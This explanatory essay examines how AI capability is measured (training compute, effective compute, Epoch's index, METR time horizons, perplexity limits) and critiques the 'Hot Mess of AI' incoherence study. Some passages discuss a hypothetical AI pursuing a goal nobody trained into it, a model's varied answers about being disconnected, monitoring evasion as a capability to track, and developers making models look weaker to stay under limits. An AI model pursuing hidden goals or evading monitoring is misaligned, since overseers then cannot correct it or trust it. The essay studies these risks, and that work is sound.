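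For each level of pre-training compute, the researchers estimated the score that 98 percent of models stay below, rather than the average score. This is roughly the best that developers have achieved with a base model trained on that much compute. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to these estimates, so the score rises with the logarithm of compute and eventually levels off. At 10^24 FLOP, the curve gives 83 percent for following instructions, 54 percent for hard mathematics problems and 42 percent for graduate-level science questions.

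Base models, which have had no post-training, often scored lower than base models trained with less compute. Zhang and colleagues checked how often scores dropped as compute increased, and drops were much rarer among the best post-trained models. Their curve is no evidence that these models improved more steadily, because they allowed only curves that never fall.

To test whether the relationship lasts, the researchers fitted curves to the models of one period and checked them against the models of the next. Each curve was meant to have 98 percent of models below it, and on four of the six benchmarks the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of that. Mathematics was the main exception, because new models kept scoring above the old curve. The estimated best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent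 at the end. Newer models of that size may have trained on more text, so this isn't a comparison at equal compute, but extra text alone seems unlikely to explain the rise.

This supports using compute as a proxy, because it suggests that a larger pre-training run raises the ceiling on what post-training can achieve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential more reliably than its raw score. Knowing a model's potential helps a company decide how large a model to train, but someone comparing two finished models needs to know what they can already do, and most models are well below their ceiling.

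Knowing the compute also improves accuracy only modestly. Across all six benchmarks and all periods, the curve missed its target share by 2.2 percentage points on newer models, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Because the data come from existing models rather than an experiment, some of the rise may reflect the extra care developers take in post-training a model that was expensive to build.

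Zhang and colleagues also condensed the six scores into a few statistical factors, each a weighted sum of the scores. Three factors accounted for about 95 percent of the differences between models, but only the first clearly rose with compute. Defenders of compute can also cite this result, since the first factor is the largest and looks a little like Spearman's general ability. But two models with equal compute can still differ systematically along the other two factors, and a single FLOP count doesn't capture those differences.

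### Effective compute as a repair

The usual way to fix the measure is to give credit for better methods. Suppose an old recipe needs 3 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new one gets there with 10^23. The new recipe needs a third of the compute, so researchers give it a multiplier of 3. Effective compute is the multiplier times the actual compute:

3 × 10^23 = 3 × (1 × 10^23)

The two models now have the same effective compute, as they should if it is to reflect their ability. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. It could also account for post-training, which, according to estimates they cite, can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute.

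But the multiplier of 3 came from the loss, and someone had to measure the loss on the finished models. Suppose the new model had done better, reaching a loss for which the old recipe needs 10^24 FLOP. Its multiplier would have been 10 and its effective compute 10^24, although its developers had trained it with exactly the same number of operations. In general, if S is the new model's result and C_old(S) is what the old recipe needs to reach it, then

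effective compute = [C_old(S) / C] × C = C_old(S)

The model's actual compute, C, cancels out, leaving only its test result, expressed in FLOP. This also happens with InfiX AI's efficiency measure, and it doesn't depend on the particular formula. The measure guarantees that models with more effective compute make fewer mistakes on the test that supplied S, so a researcher who finds this pattern has discovered nothing. Raw compute had the advantage of avoiding this circularity.

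A researcher can avoid this circularity the way a held-out test does, by estimating the multiplier from some models and applying it to others, or by measuring it on one kind of task and studying behavior on another. The simplest version is to measure it on small models, which are cheap to train, and use it for large ones.

A single multiplier can convert training compute into effective compute only if it is the same at every scale, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important multipliers vary with scale. They also depend on which older training recipe is the baseline. For a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers, the multiplier grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. Both figures are correct, so the same models' effective compute rises much faster when LSTMs are the baseline.

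The multiplier also depends on the choice of test. In Patel and Han's experiments at 10^19 FLOP, the model trained with NeoX's recipe did worse on their benchmarks than the one trained with GPT-2's, but it predicted held-out text better, so the NeoX recipe's multiplier is below 1 on the benchmarks and above 1 on the text. Patel and Han expect that a test of coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers again.

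Even figures for raw compute sometimes depend on test results. Many companies no longer publish their compute, so others estimate it. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a figure inferred from the model's benchmark scores. It places GPT-4.1 above 10^25 FLOP partly because that model outperformed GPT-4.5. These are sensible guesses for a list of large models, but using them to show that compute predicts benchmark scores is partly circular.

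### When raw compute ranks models well

Researchers can largely control for the causes of these exceptions. A ranking by raw compute is reliable if the models come from one family and share a network design, kind of training text, post-training procedure and reasoning budget. Parameters and tokens should also be sensibly balanced at every size, and either all of the models or none should have learned from a teacher model. Heim and Koessler likewise tie compute to capability for a given architecture and training algorithm, and Barak limited his claim to a single architecture.

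The eight Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, come fairly close. Meta released them within eight months, so tmychow could assume that training efficiency had hardly changed in between. The success with GPT-4.5 is some evidence that such a trend can sometimes carry over to another company's models, but it is weaker than it seems because it depends on the assumption that GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, only about three times its figure for GPT-4 Turbo.

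The requirement about post-training is easy to overlook because many researchers test base models to avoid the effects of post-training. SII and Xinxu AI found that the ranking of base models by score does not reliably stay the same after post-training. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about finished models should therefore test finished models, all post-trained the same way.

Even within a family, the models being compared should differ widely in training compute. The 6ND estimate for Gopher was about 20 percent below a more detailed count, so a difference of that size between two estimates may not be real. Errors this small don't change the order of models whose compute differs tenfold.

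## Capability scales built from test results

Researchers need a measure other than raw compute to compare models from different families. The main alternative is to infer each model's ability from its results on many tests. A plain average of those results would be misleading, because developers rarely run every model on the same tests, and scoring 60 percent on a hard test may require more ability than scoring 90 percent on an easy one.

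### Item response theory

Psychologists face the same problem when they compare people who have taken different exams. Their solution is item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(D − A))

where A is ability and D is difficulty, both on the same scale. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent when ability is one unit higher than difficulty and to 88 percent when it is two units higher, and it falls to 27 percent when ability is one unit lower. Lewis points out that the Elo ratings of chess players rest on essentially the same equation, with an opponent in place of the question.

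Nobody can observe A or D directly, so a program searches for the values that best fit the test results. Suppose model X scores 88 percent on an easy set of questions and 50 percent on a hard set, while model Y has taken only the easy set and scored 50 percent. If we give the easy set a difficulty of 0, X must have an ability of 2 and Y an ability of 0. The hard set must then have a difficulty of 2, since X gets half of it right. The formula predicts that Y would score 12 percent on the hard set. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would change none of these predictions.

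Some tests separate strong from weak models more sharply than others. Most applications therefore add a slope, α, called discrimination:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(A − D)))

A model whose capability is one unit above a test's difficulty scores 88 percent if α is 2, but 62 percent if α is 0.5.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies this method to AI in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, according to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The index treats each benchmark as a single question and uses a model's score on it in place of the chance of a correct answer. By Lewis's count, the index covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and the typical model has been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

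The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets them by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. On an earlier version of the scale, GPT-5's value was 2.7. All the other values are estimates. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, but their 90 percent intervals overlap almost completely, so it isn't clear from the data which is more capable. The interval for StableLM, a weak model from 2023, runs from 33 to 72.

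A model trained with more compute can score lower on the index. Grok-3 was trained with more than four times as much compute as most of the Claude models released in 2026, but its index value is 139. The Claude models that Epoch AI lists from February to July 2026 all have values of at least 152.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Its values are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the same page, but for the older models whose values Anthropic has published, the two indexes are within about two and a half points of each other. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because most of the models in Anthropic's version come from Epoch AI's public dataset.

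The index becomes circular when a study examines behavior on one of the index's benchmarks, because the same wrong answers affect both measurements. A researcher can fix this by recalculating the index without that benchmark, but the remaining benchmarks may share a source of error with it. For example, a model that often writes its answers in a form the marking programs can't read loses marks on every benchmark, so its low index value partly reflects the same formatting fault that appears on the benchmark under study.

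### Observational scaling laws

Fitting an ordinary scaling law requires a series of expensive training runs. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws, which use existing models instead. They collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models and used principal component analysis to extract what the scores had in common, much as psychologists extract the g-factor from people's test results. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models, then finds further sums that capture what is left. Because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, a few such sums can replace a long list of scores.

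The next step relates this inferred ability to compute within each family of models:

ability = a + b × log C

Each family has its own a and b. In an invented example with base-10 logarithms, two families both have b = 1, but a is −22 for the first and −21.5 for the second. With 10^24 FLOP, the first family reaches an ability of 2 and the second reaches 2.5. The second needs only about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP to reach 2. Compute therefore ranks models correctly within either family but can misrank models from different families.

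Ruan and colleagues' central hypothesis is that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. This simplification is useful but probably goes too far, because only one of three common factors clearly rose with compute in the larger collection that Zhang and colleagues analyzed.

Epoch AI similarly combines its index with data on training compute to estimate how much of the best models' improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better software. On the index's original scale, those models improved by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

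Relating a common factor to compute isn't circular, as long as nobody inferred the compute figures from benchmark scores. It would be circular to use the factor to explain one of the scores it was calculated from.

### METR's time horizon

In the Epoch Capabilities Index, the difficulty of a benchmark depends on how models do on it. METR uses a yardstick outside the models, which is how long a skilled human takes to complete a task. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. The formula is again item response theory:

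P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task and h is the model's time horizon. The difficulty is the logarithm of t, and the ability is the logarithm of h. With base-2 logarithms and an α of 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete 73 percent of two-hour tasks and 27 percent of eight-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes.

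On METR's first set of tasks, from March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold each year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier pace. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

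Long horizons are hard to measure. METR (2026) noted in January that it had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that when Claude Opus 4.6 came out, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved so much of the test that few tasks were left to show where its limit lay.

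The length of a task also depends on who does it. Lewis cites METR's finding that, on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code, its own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired. A task that took the hired people 20 hours would take the engineers about two.

The formula can also lower a model's horizon when its results improve. Lewis reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes reduces its horizon by about 25 percent. He attributes this to the single slope, which has to fit both short and long tasks. Perfect results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it drops to 50 percent sooner. This is awkward for a measure of ability, but the fall is small compared with the differences between generations of models.

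A time horizon is a safe measure of capability in a study of, say, flattery in short conversations, but a poor one in a study of whether more capable models stay consistent over long tasks. A model that loses track halfway through a long task fails it, and the failure shortens its horizon. A finding that models with longer horizons lose track less often would therefore follow largely from how the horizon is measured.

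### Predicting text

A model's loss is a measure that falls between its training compute and its test scores. Like a test score, it depends on how well the trained network performs, so wasted computation doesn't improve it. But developers can measure it before post-training begins, without choosing questions or marking answers.

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to set limits on AI development (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He argues that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly from progress in compression, so a measure based on perplexity could serve as "a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Developers would agree on a first limit and commit not to cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior, such as a successor to today's programs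 that monitor a model's written reasoning.

OpenAI has tracked the measure since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

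Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December and published the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing their training or the evaluation's format, and a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Lorica reports a related worry from Anthropic's reply, that developers could use the time below the limit to find better training methods.

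Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, which oaoage reproduces, support the point about reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's index shows the same pattern:

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

Capability can also rise over several generations of models with little change in loss. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153.

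Pachocki had already acknowledged this gap and the difficulty of comparing companies' figures, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). He also said that perplexity has no direct connection to tests that developers could use to decide what to do, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

Models from different companies are hard to compare by loss per token, partly because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, with a total loss of 12. If one company's method divides the passage into 12 tokens and the other's into 16, the losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75, although the models predict the passage equally well.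 Measuring the loss in bits per byte removes this difference, but researchers would also need a common text, because each company currently measures loss on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think an outside group could put one together fairly easily.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to catch a trick this crude, but they also describe cases where it would be unclear whether a company was cheating, such as when it trains its models to predict several tokens at once. A company trying to stay under a limit would want its models to look less capable than they are, so a measure that works well for research could fail when used to enforce one.

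Ivanov offers some evidence that the choice of text matters less than critics feared. He measured the loss of open models on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, and corrected for differences in tokens. Whichever collection he used, the loss and the release date together predicted a model's score on Epoch AI's index quite accurately. If his result held for the leading companies, which he considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

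Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This seems the better approach for limiting development. But perplexity has one clear advantage for studying how behavior changes with capability, because it is calculated from prediction errors on a separate body of text and not from the count of a model's wrong answers. Perplexity is circular only for behavior measured from those same predictions, such as how much probability a model gives to the right word in that text.

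### Rankings without equal steps

Even if a scale ranks models correctly, the distances between them may mean little. Places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not the size of the gaps between them. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, also has equal steps, and a ratio scale, such as time in seconds, has a true zero as well. Lewis argues that every measure of AI capability is at best ordinal.

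Lewis's reason is that any such measurement involves two inferences, from the score to whatever the test measures, and from there to what we care about. If you get six out of ten on a mathematics test and I get four, you are probably better at mathematics. That conclusion only requires both inferences to be broadly right. It would be absurd to conclude that you are 50 percent better, because that requires both to be almost exact. Lewis thinks they are almost exact for running speed, but not for mathematics, football or AI.

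In Epoch AI's index, the distances between models come from the S-shaped curve in the formula. On this curve, a rise from 27 to 50 percent on a benchmark represents the same gain in ability as a rise from 50 to 73 percent. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem because the broad picture stays the same. He worries more about the assumption that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the method still ranks the models, but the distances between them could be almost anything.

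For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters have index values of 115, 125 and 129. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters, a factor of nearly nine, added 10 points. Going from 70 to 405 billion, a factor of nearly six, added only 3.5 points, whereas the same gain per doubling of size would have added about 8. The returns to size may have diminished, or a point may represent more ability higher up the scale. The index doesn't show which explanation is right, and the uncertainty in the estimates adds to the difficulty.

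The steps of a capability scale could be made equal in terms of the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Lewis objects that being good at answering mathematics questions is not quite the same as being good at mathematics. He finds the odds misleading even in chess, where winning is nearly the whole point. The best programs no longer lose to any human, but we might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess.

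Time horizons look more promising because hours have equal steps and a true zero, but equal steps in time may not be equal steps in capability. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719. If minutes measured capability, the gain between them would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time humans need to complete a task grows exponentially with how hard they find it. In that case, the logarithm of the horizon is closer to what we mean by ability. Epoch AI also uses the logarithm when it looks for changes in the pace of progress.

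Putting time horizons on a logarithmic scale doesn't make the steps equal either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Increasing a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

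Loss has exact units but the same weakness. Lewis compares it to human reaction time, since someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable loss if that minimum is 0.60, but only about an eighth if it is 0.30.

Lewis still sees some use in measurement. We can often put large gaps in rough order. For example, the United States is much further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland. He also allows that AI research may one day produce a theory that does for capability what thermodynamics did for temperature. Meanwhile, ranks are enough for researchers who only ask whether a behavior becomes more or less common in more capable models.

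Training compute has the equal steps that the other scales lack, but they are steps in computation rather than capability. An extra 10^23 FLOP is the same amount of arithmetic in any training run, but its effect on the loss depends on the size of the run. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, adding it to a run of 10^23 FLOP doubles the compute and lowers the loss by over 3 percent, while adding it to a run of 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.05 percent.

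## Intelligence and incoherence: one study, several measures

Training compute, a capability index, a time horizon and a loss can all be called intelligence, though they don't rank models in the same order. Using one word for different quantities is called term overloading, and it does harm when readers mistake a result about one quantity for a result about another. In the study that introduced error-incoherence, Hägele and colleagues used two overloaded words as main terms, "incoherence" and "intelligence". They changed "incoherence" after critics attacked it, but kept "intelligence".

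### Words that promise too much

In 1976, the year of Moravec's essay on raw power, the computer scientist Drew McDermott told his colleagues to stop naming parts of their programs after mental faculties. In a passage quoted in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he argued that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what he needs to prove. The researcher should call it "G0034" and see whether he can still persuade anyone that it understands something. McDermott called labels like "UNDERSTAND" "wishful mnemonics". *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Paine, 2009), a blog post named after McDermott's paper, explains that they describe what the programmer would like the program to do. McDermott admitted making the mistakes he ridiculed.

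Mitchell finds the same habit in how researchers name benchmarks. They name a test after the skill they hope it measures, and journalists then write headlines saying that computers are getting better than humans at reading.

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe three forms of the problem. Sometimes researchers coin a technical term with a suggestive everyday meaning, such as "curiosity" for a training technique, and the term implies that meaning without an argument for it. Sometimes they stretch a term that already has an exact meaning. "Deconvolution", for instance, is the reversal of a mathematical operation called convolution, but many deep learning papers use it for a different operation, so a reader may not know which one a new paper means. Other words already have several meanings. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called these suitcase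 words, and Lipton and Steinhardt count "intelligence" among them. They accept the word in the name of a university department of artificial intelligence, but they object to an equation with "intelligence" as one of its terms, because it assumes that a single number can cover all the word's meanings.

In this scheme, "incoherence" is a suggestive technical term, and a more exact label may be enough to fix it. "Intelligence" is a suitcase word, so a writer has to separate its several meanings before choosing more exact labels.

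Such words encourage two mistakes that psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name, and the jangle fallacy is to assume that they differ because their names do. According to Wikipedia, Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy in 1904, and Truman Kelley coined the double name in 1927. Kelley's example was "achievement" and "intelligence", which people treated as distinct although the evidence suggested that they largely overlapped. Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle* (2020) quotes a 1995 complaint by the psychologist Jack Block that both fallacies waste scientific time. The jingle fallacy "suggests agreements that do not exist", while the jangle fallacy leads researchers to reinvent old ideas under new labels. Both fallacies persist in psychology, and according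 to *Overarching Principles for the Organization of Socioemotional Constructs*, they have held back research on how people handle emotions and social situations.

### Fourteen people and sixty entities

The incoherence study follows a survey that Sohl-Dickstein ran in 2023. He doubted an assumption behind many arguments about the dangers of AI, that a superintelligent system would pursue one fixed goal with great consistency. He pointed out that humans, who seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, constantly change their goals and sabotage themselves. He proposed a "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

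Neither intelligence nor coherence had an accepted measure, so he asked people for their opinions. This was reasonable because the argument he wanted to test relies on the same vague concepts.

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people, all of whom had or were working toward a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, for a total of 60 entities. Five people, one of whom had also written the list of organisms, then sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and he shuffled the list for each person.

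The people ranking intelligence were asked "How intelligent is this entity?" They were told in a note that the question was "about capability" and "explicitly not about competence", and that they should ignore, as far as possible, "how effective the entity is at utilizing its intelligence". The people ranking coherence were asked one question phrased three ways: how well the entity's behavior fits the pursuit of a single fixed utility function (a numerical score for how good each outcome is), how well it fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

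Within each group (living creatures, institutions and machine learning models), entities ranked higher for intelligence were ranked lower for coherence. Raters largely agreed about intelligence, even across different kinds of entity, but their coherence rankings varied greatly. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that people may have interpreted the coherence question differently, and that this should make us suspicious of what it measured.

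The raters could agree on how to rank intelligence without agreeing on a definition of it. Two dozen experts once gave two dozen definitions, but few people would dispute that a crow is smarter than a sea anemone. Agreement would be harder to reach on two language models of similar ability, which is the comparison researchers usually need. The raters also had to make some odd decisions. At least one put every institution above every individual human, reasoning that institutions consist of humans.

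Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment and raised several doubts himself. One is that we understand fewer of a crow's actions than of a sea anemone's, so the crow may seem less coherent even if it isn't. A commenter on his post raised another doubt, about the institutions. If companies become famous by being either clever or well coordinated, a famous company that isn't clever must be well coordinated. The two qualities will then seem to conflict in a list of famous companies, even if they are unrelated. The institutions in the study were probably chosen because they were famous.

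When he proposed replacing such opinions with measurable proxies, he already had candidate proxies for intelligence, including training compute. He thought finding a good measure of coherence would itself be a major research contribution.

### Splitting the errors

Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, provide such a measure in their 2026 study. For each exam question, they collected 30 answers from the same model, three with each of ten different sets of worked examples. They then split the model's error into consistent mistakes (bias) and inconsistency (variance). Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

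An invented example shows how this works for one multiple-choice question with the right answer A. Write each answer as a row of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. An answer of B is then 0, 1, 0, 0, and the right answer is 1, 0, 0, 0. They differ by 1 in two places, so the squared distance between them is 2. The model's total error is the average squared distance of its answers from the right one. To get the bias, average the model's answers first and then take the squared distance of that average from the right answer. The variance is how far the individual answers lie from their own average, again squared and averaged. Three models that each answer ten times might do as follows:

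| Ten answers | Total error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
| A five times, B five times | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

When a question has only one tempting wrong answer, error-incoherence on this measure is the share of answers that are right. The most accurate of the three models is therefore the most incoherent, and the model that is always wrong is perfectly coherent. This pattern doesn't hold over a whole test. If a model keeps making the same mistake on one question but starts always getting another right, where its answers used to vary, it becomes less incoherent as it improves. The study's main charts use a version of the split based on logarithms of probabilities, but Hägele and colleagues got similar patterns with the version shown here.

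"The Hot Mess of AI" studies what kind of failure to expect from very capable AI. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal would make errors with high bias. An incoherent system, or "hot mess", would make errors with high variance, and its failures would look more like industrial accidents. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and gave a different answer on almost every attempt. This example isn't typical, because it was chosen for having one of the highest variances in the data.

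The main models were Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all far behind the best models of late 2026. The tests included MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), programming tasks and questionnaires about safety. The most consistent finding, which held on every test, was that errors were more incoherent where models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions.

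The LessWrong critic whose rule about alternative hypotheses was discussed earlier has another explanation for part of this. On many questions, a short chain of reasoning can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a longer one can make several look plausible. The questions themselves would then explain why longer reasoning goes with more varied answers, whichever model answered them.

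The results for model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long one of the larger Qwen3 models had reasoned about them, using long reasoning as a sign of difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. Their bias fell at about the same rate in each group, but their variance fell quickly on the easy questions and slowly on the hardest. As the models grew, their errors therefore became less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest. Google's Gemma 3 models also became more incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions as they grew, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't.

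RobertM (2026) points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions. RobertM reads the size results overall as leaning towards larger models being more coherent, with coherence unchanged or rising in most experiments, and considers Qwen3's upward slopes in incoherence to be noise. The post originally claimed that coherence rose with size in "almost every experiment", but RobertM withdrew this as sloppy after a commenter objected.

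### One heading for three kinds of intelligence

One chart in the study brings together the evidence on intelligence. In the blog version, its caption begins "Larger and more intelligent systems are often more incoherent in their errors". The three panels under that heading compare quite different things:

| What stands for intelligence | What stands for incoherence | Result as intelligence rises |
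|---|---|---|
| Parameter count of language models | Variance as a share of error on exam questions | Less on easy questions, no less or even more on hard ones |
| Average rank from five people | Average rank from six other people, reversed | More |
| Parameter count of toy models | Variance as a share of error in reaching a target | More |

The toy models learn an optimization task unrelated to language. A hand-written program moves in small steps toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions, and the models learn to predict its next step, written out as digits. They range from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters. After training, each model generates its own path of 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so inconsistency made up a larger share of the remaining error. The smaller models had less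 variance partly because they eventually lost the right path and got stuck.

The toy models apparently all trained on the same amount of data, so by the 6ND rule a model with a hundred times the parameters also used about a hundred times the training compute. This panel therefore comes closest to using compute as the measure of intelligence. But the word "intelligence" fits worse here than in any other panel, because the largest toy model can do only one thing, and we would normally call it more accurate than the smallest, not smarter.

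Hägele and colleagues call size an imperfect proxy for intelligence, and they don't define intelligence as size or compute. They report parameter counts for their experiments with language models. In a reply to RobertM, one of the researchers pointed out that two of the study's three settings show a robust positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence, and the third shows a mixed result. Counting the settings as evidence for one claim makes sense only if all three measure the same two things. Otherwise, it commits the jingle fallacy, which is treating different things as the same because they share a name. Results from people's opinions and a bowl-shaped surface can't override the language model results on a question about language models.

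The study also invites the jangle fallacy. It describes its models as larger, more capable, more intelligent and smarter, but in the experiments with families of language models, all four terms refer to an increase in the number of parameters. A reader could easily take them for separate findings.

Other definitions of intelligence would change the study's conclusions. Altman's formula, for example, counts the resources used to run a model as well as those used to train it, so a model becomes more intelligent when a user gives it a larger reasoning budget. When Hägele and colleagues increased the budget on GPQA, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. But when a model happened to reason for longer than it usually did on the same question, its error-incoherence rose sharply, while its accuracy hardly changed. Under Altman's formula, the study could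 therefore be used to argue that more intelligent models are more coherent or that they are less coherent, depending on whether the extra computation came from a larger budget or from variation in how long the model reasoned.

### The quarrel over "incoherence"

Most of the public argument was about the word "incoherence". RobertM complained that the study and its publicity switch between the word's technical and ordinary meanings. If a model has a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million, at least 99.9 percent of its error comes from variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent. But it almost never makes a mistake, and RobertM doesn't see why anyone should feel safe from it. By the same definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is extremely coherent.

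One of the researchers accepted the point about the broken model and said that the rock's coherence is undefined until somebody specifies what the rock was supposed to achieve. The researcher also thought the nearly perfect model should reassure us somewhat, because if it pursued a goal that nobody had trained it to pursue, that goal would probably change from one attempt to the next.

RobertM had a similar objection to treating bias as a sign of misalignment. A small toy model that misses its target every time does so because it lacks the ability to do better, not because it is pursuing some other target. Likewise, a language model that always gets the same multiplication wrong has high bias but no hidden goal.

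Drawing on McDermott's 1976 paper, a commenter on the post described the mistake as inventing something in mathematics or software, naming it after something in human minds, running experiments on it, and publishing the results as discoveries about the thing in human minds. The commenter wrote that this would be good research only if someone showed that the two are alike in all important respects. The commenter also hoped that the new meaning of "incoherence" would not spread.

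Another reader found the premise ridiculous, because the AI industry is working hard to keep models coherent over longer tasks, and METR's time horizons show that it is succeeding. This objection also commits a jingle fallacy, because it treats two different measures as one. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, while error-incoherence measures how much of a model's error comes from variance. Suppose a model fails half of its tasks, and half of its error comes from variance. A later model fails only one task in twenty, but nine-tenths of its error comes from variance. The later model is better at long tasks but also more "incoherent".

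Another commenter pointed out that inconsistency can be a sign of skill. The best strategy in rock paper scissors is to choose at random, so an ideal player's moves vary from game to game. This doesn't affect the exam results, since no one improves an exam answer by choosing at random, but it makes the measure harder to apply to the competitive situations in which a very capable AI might be most dangerous.

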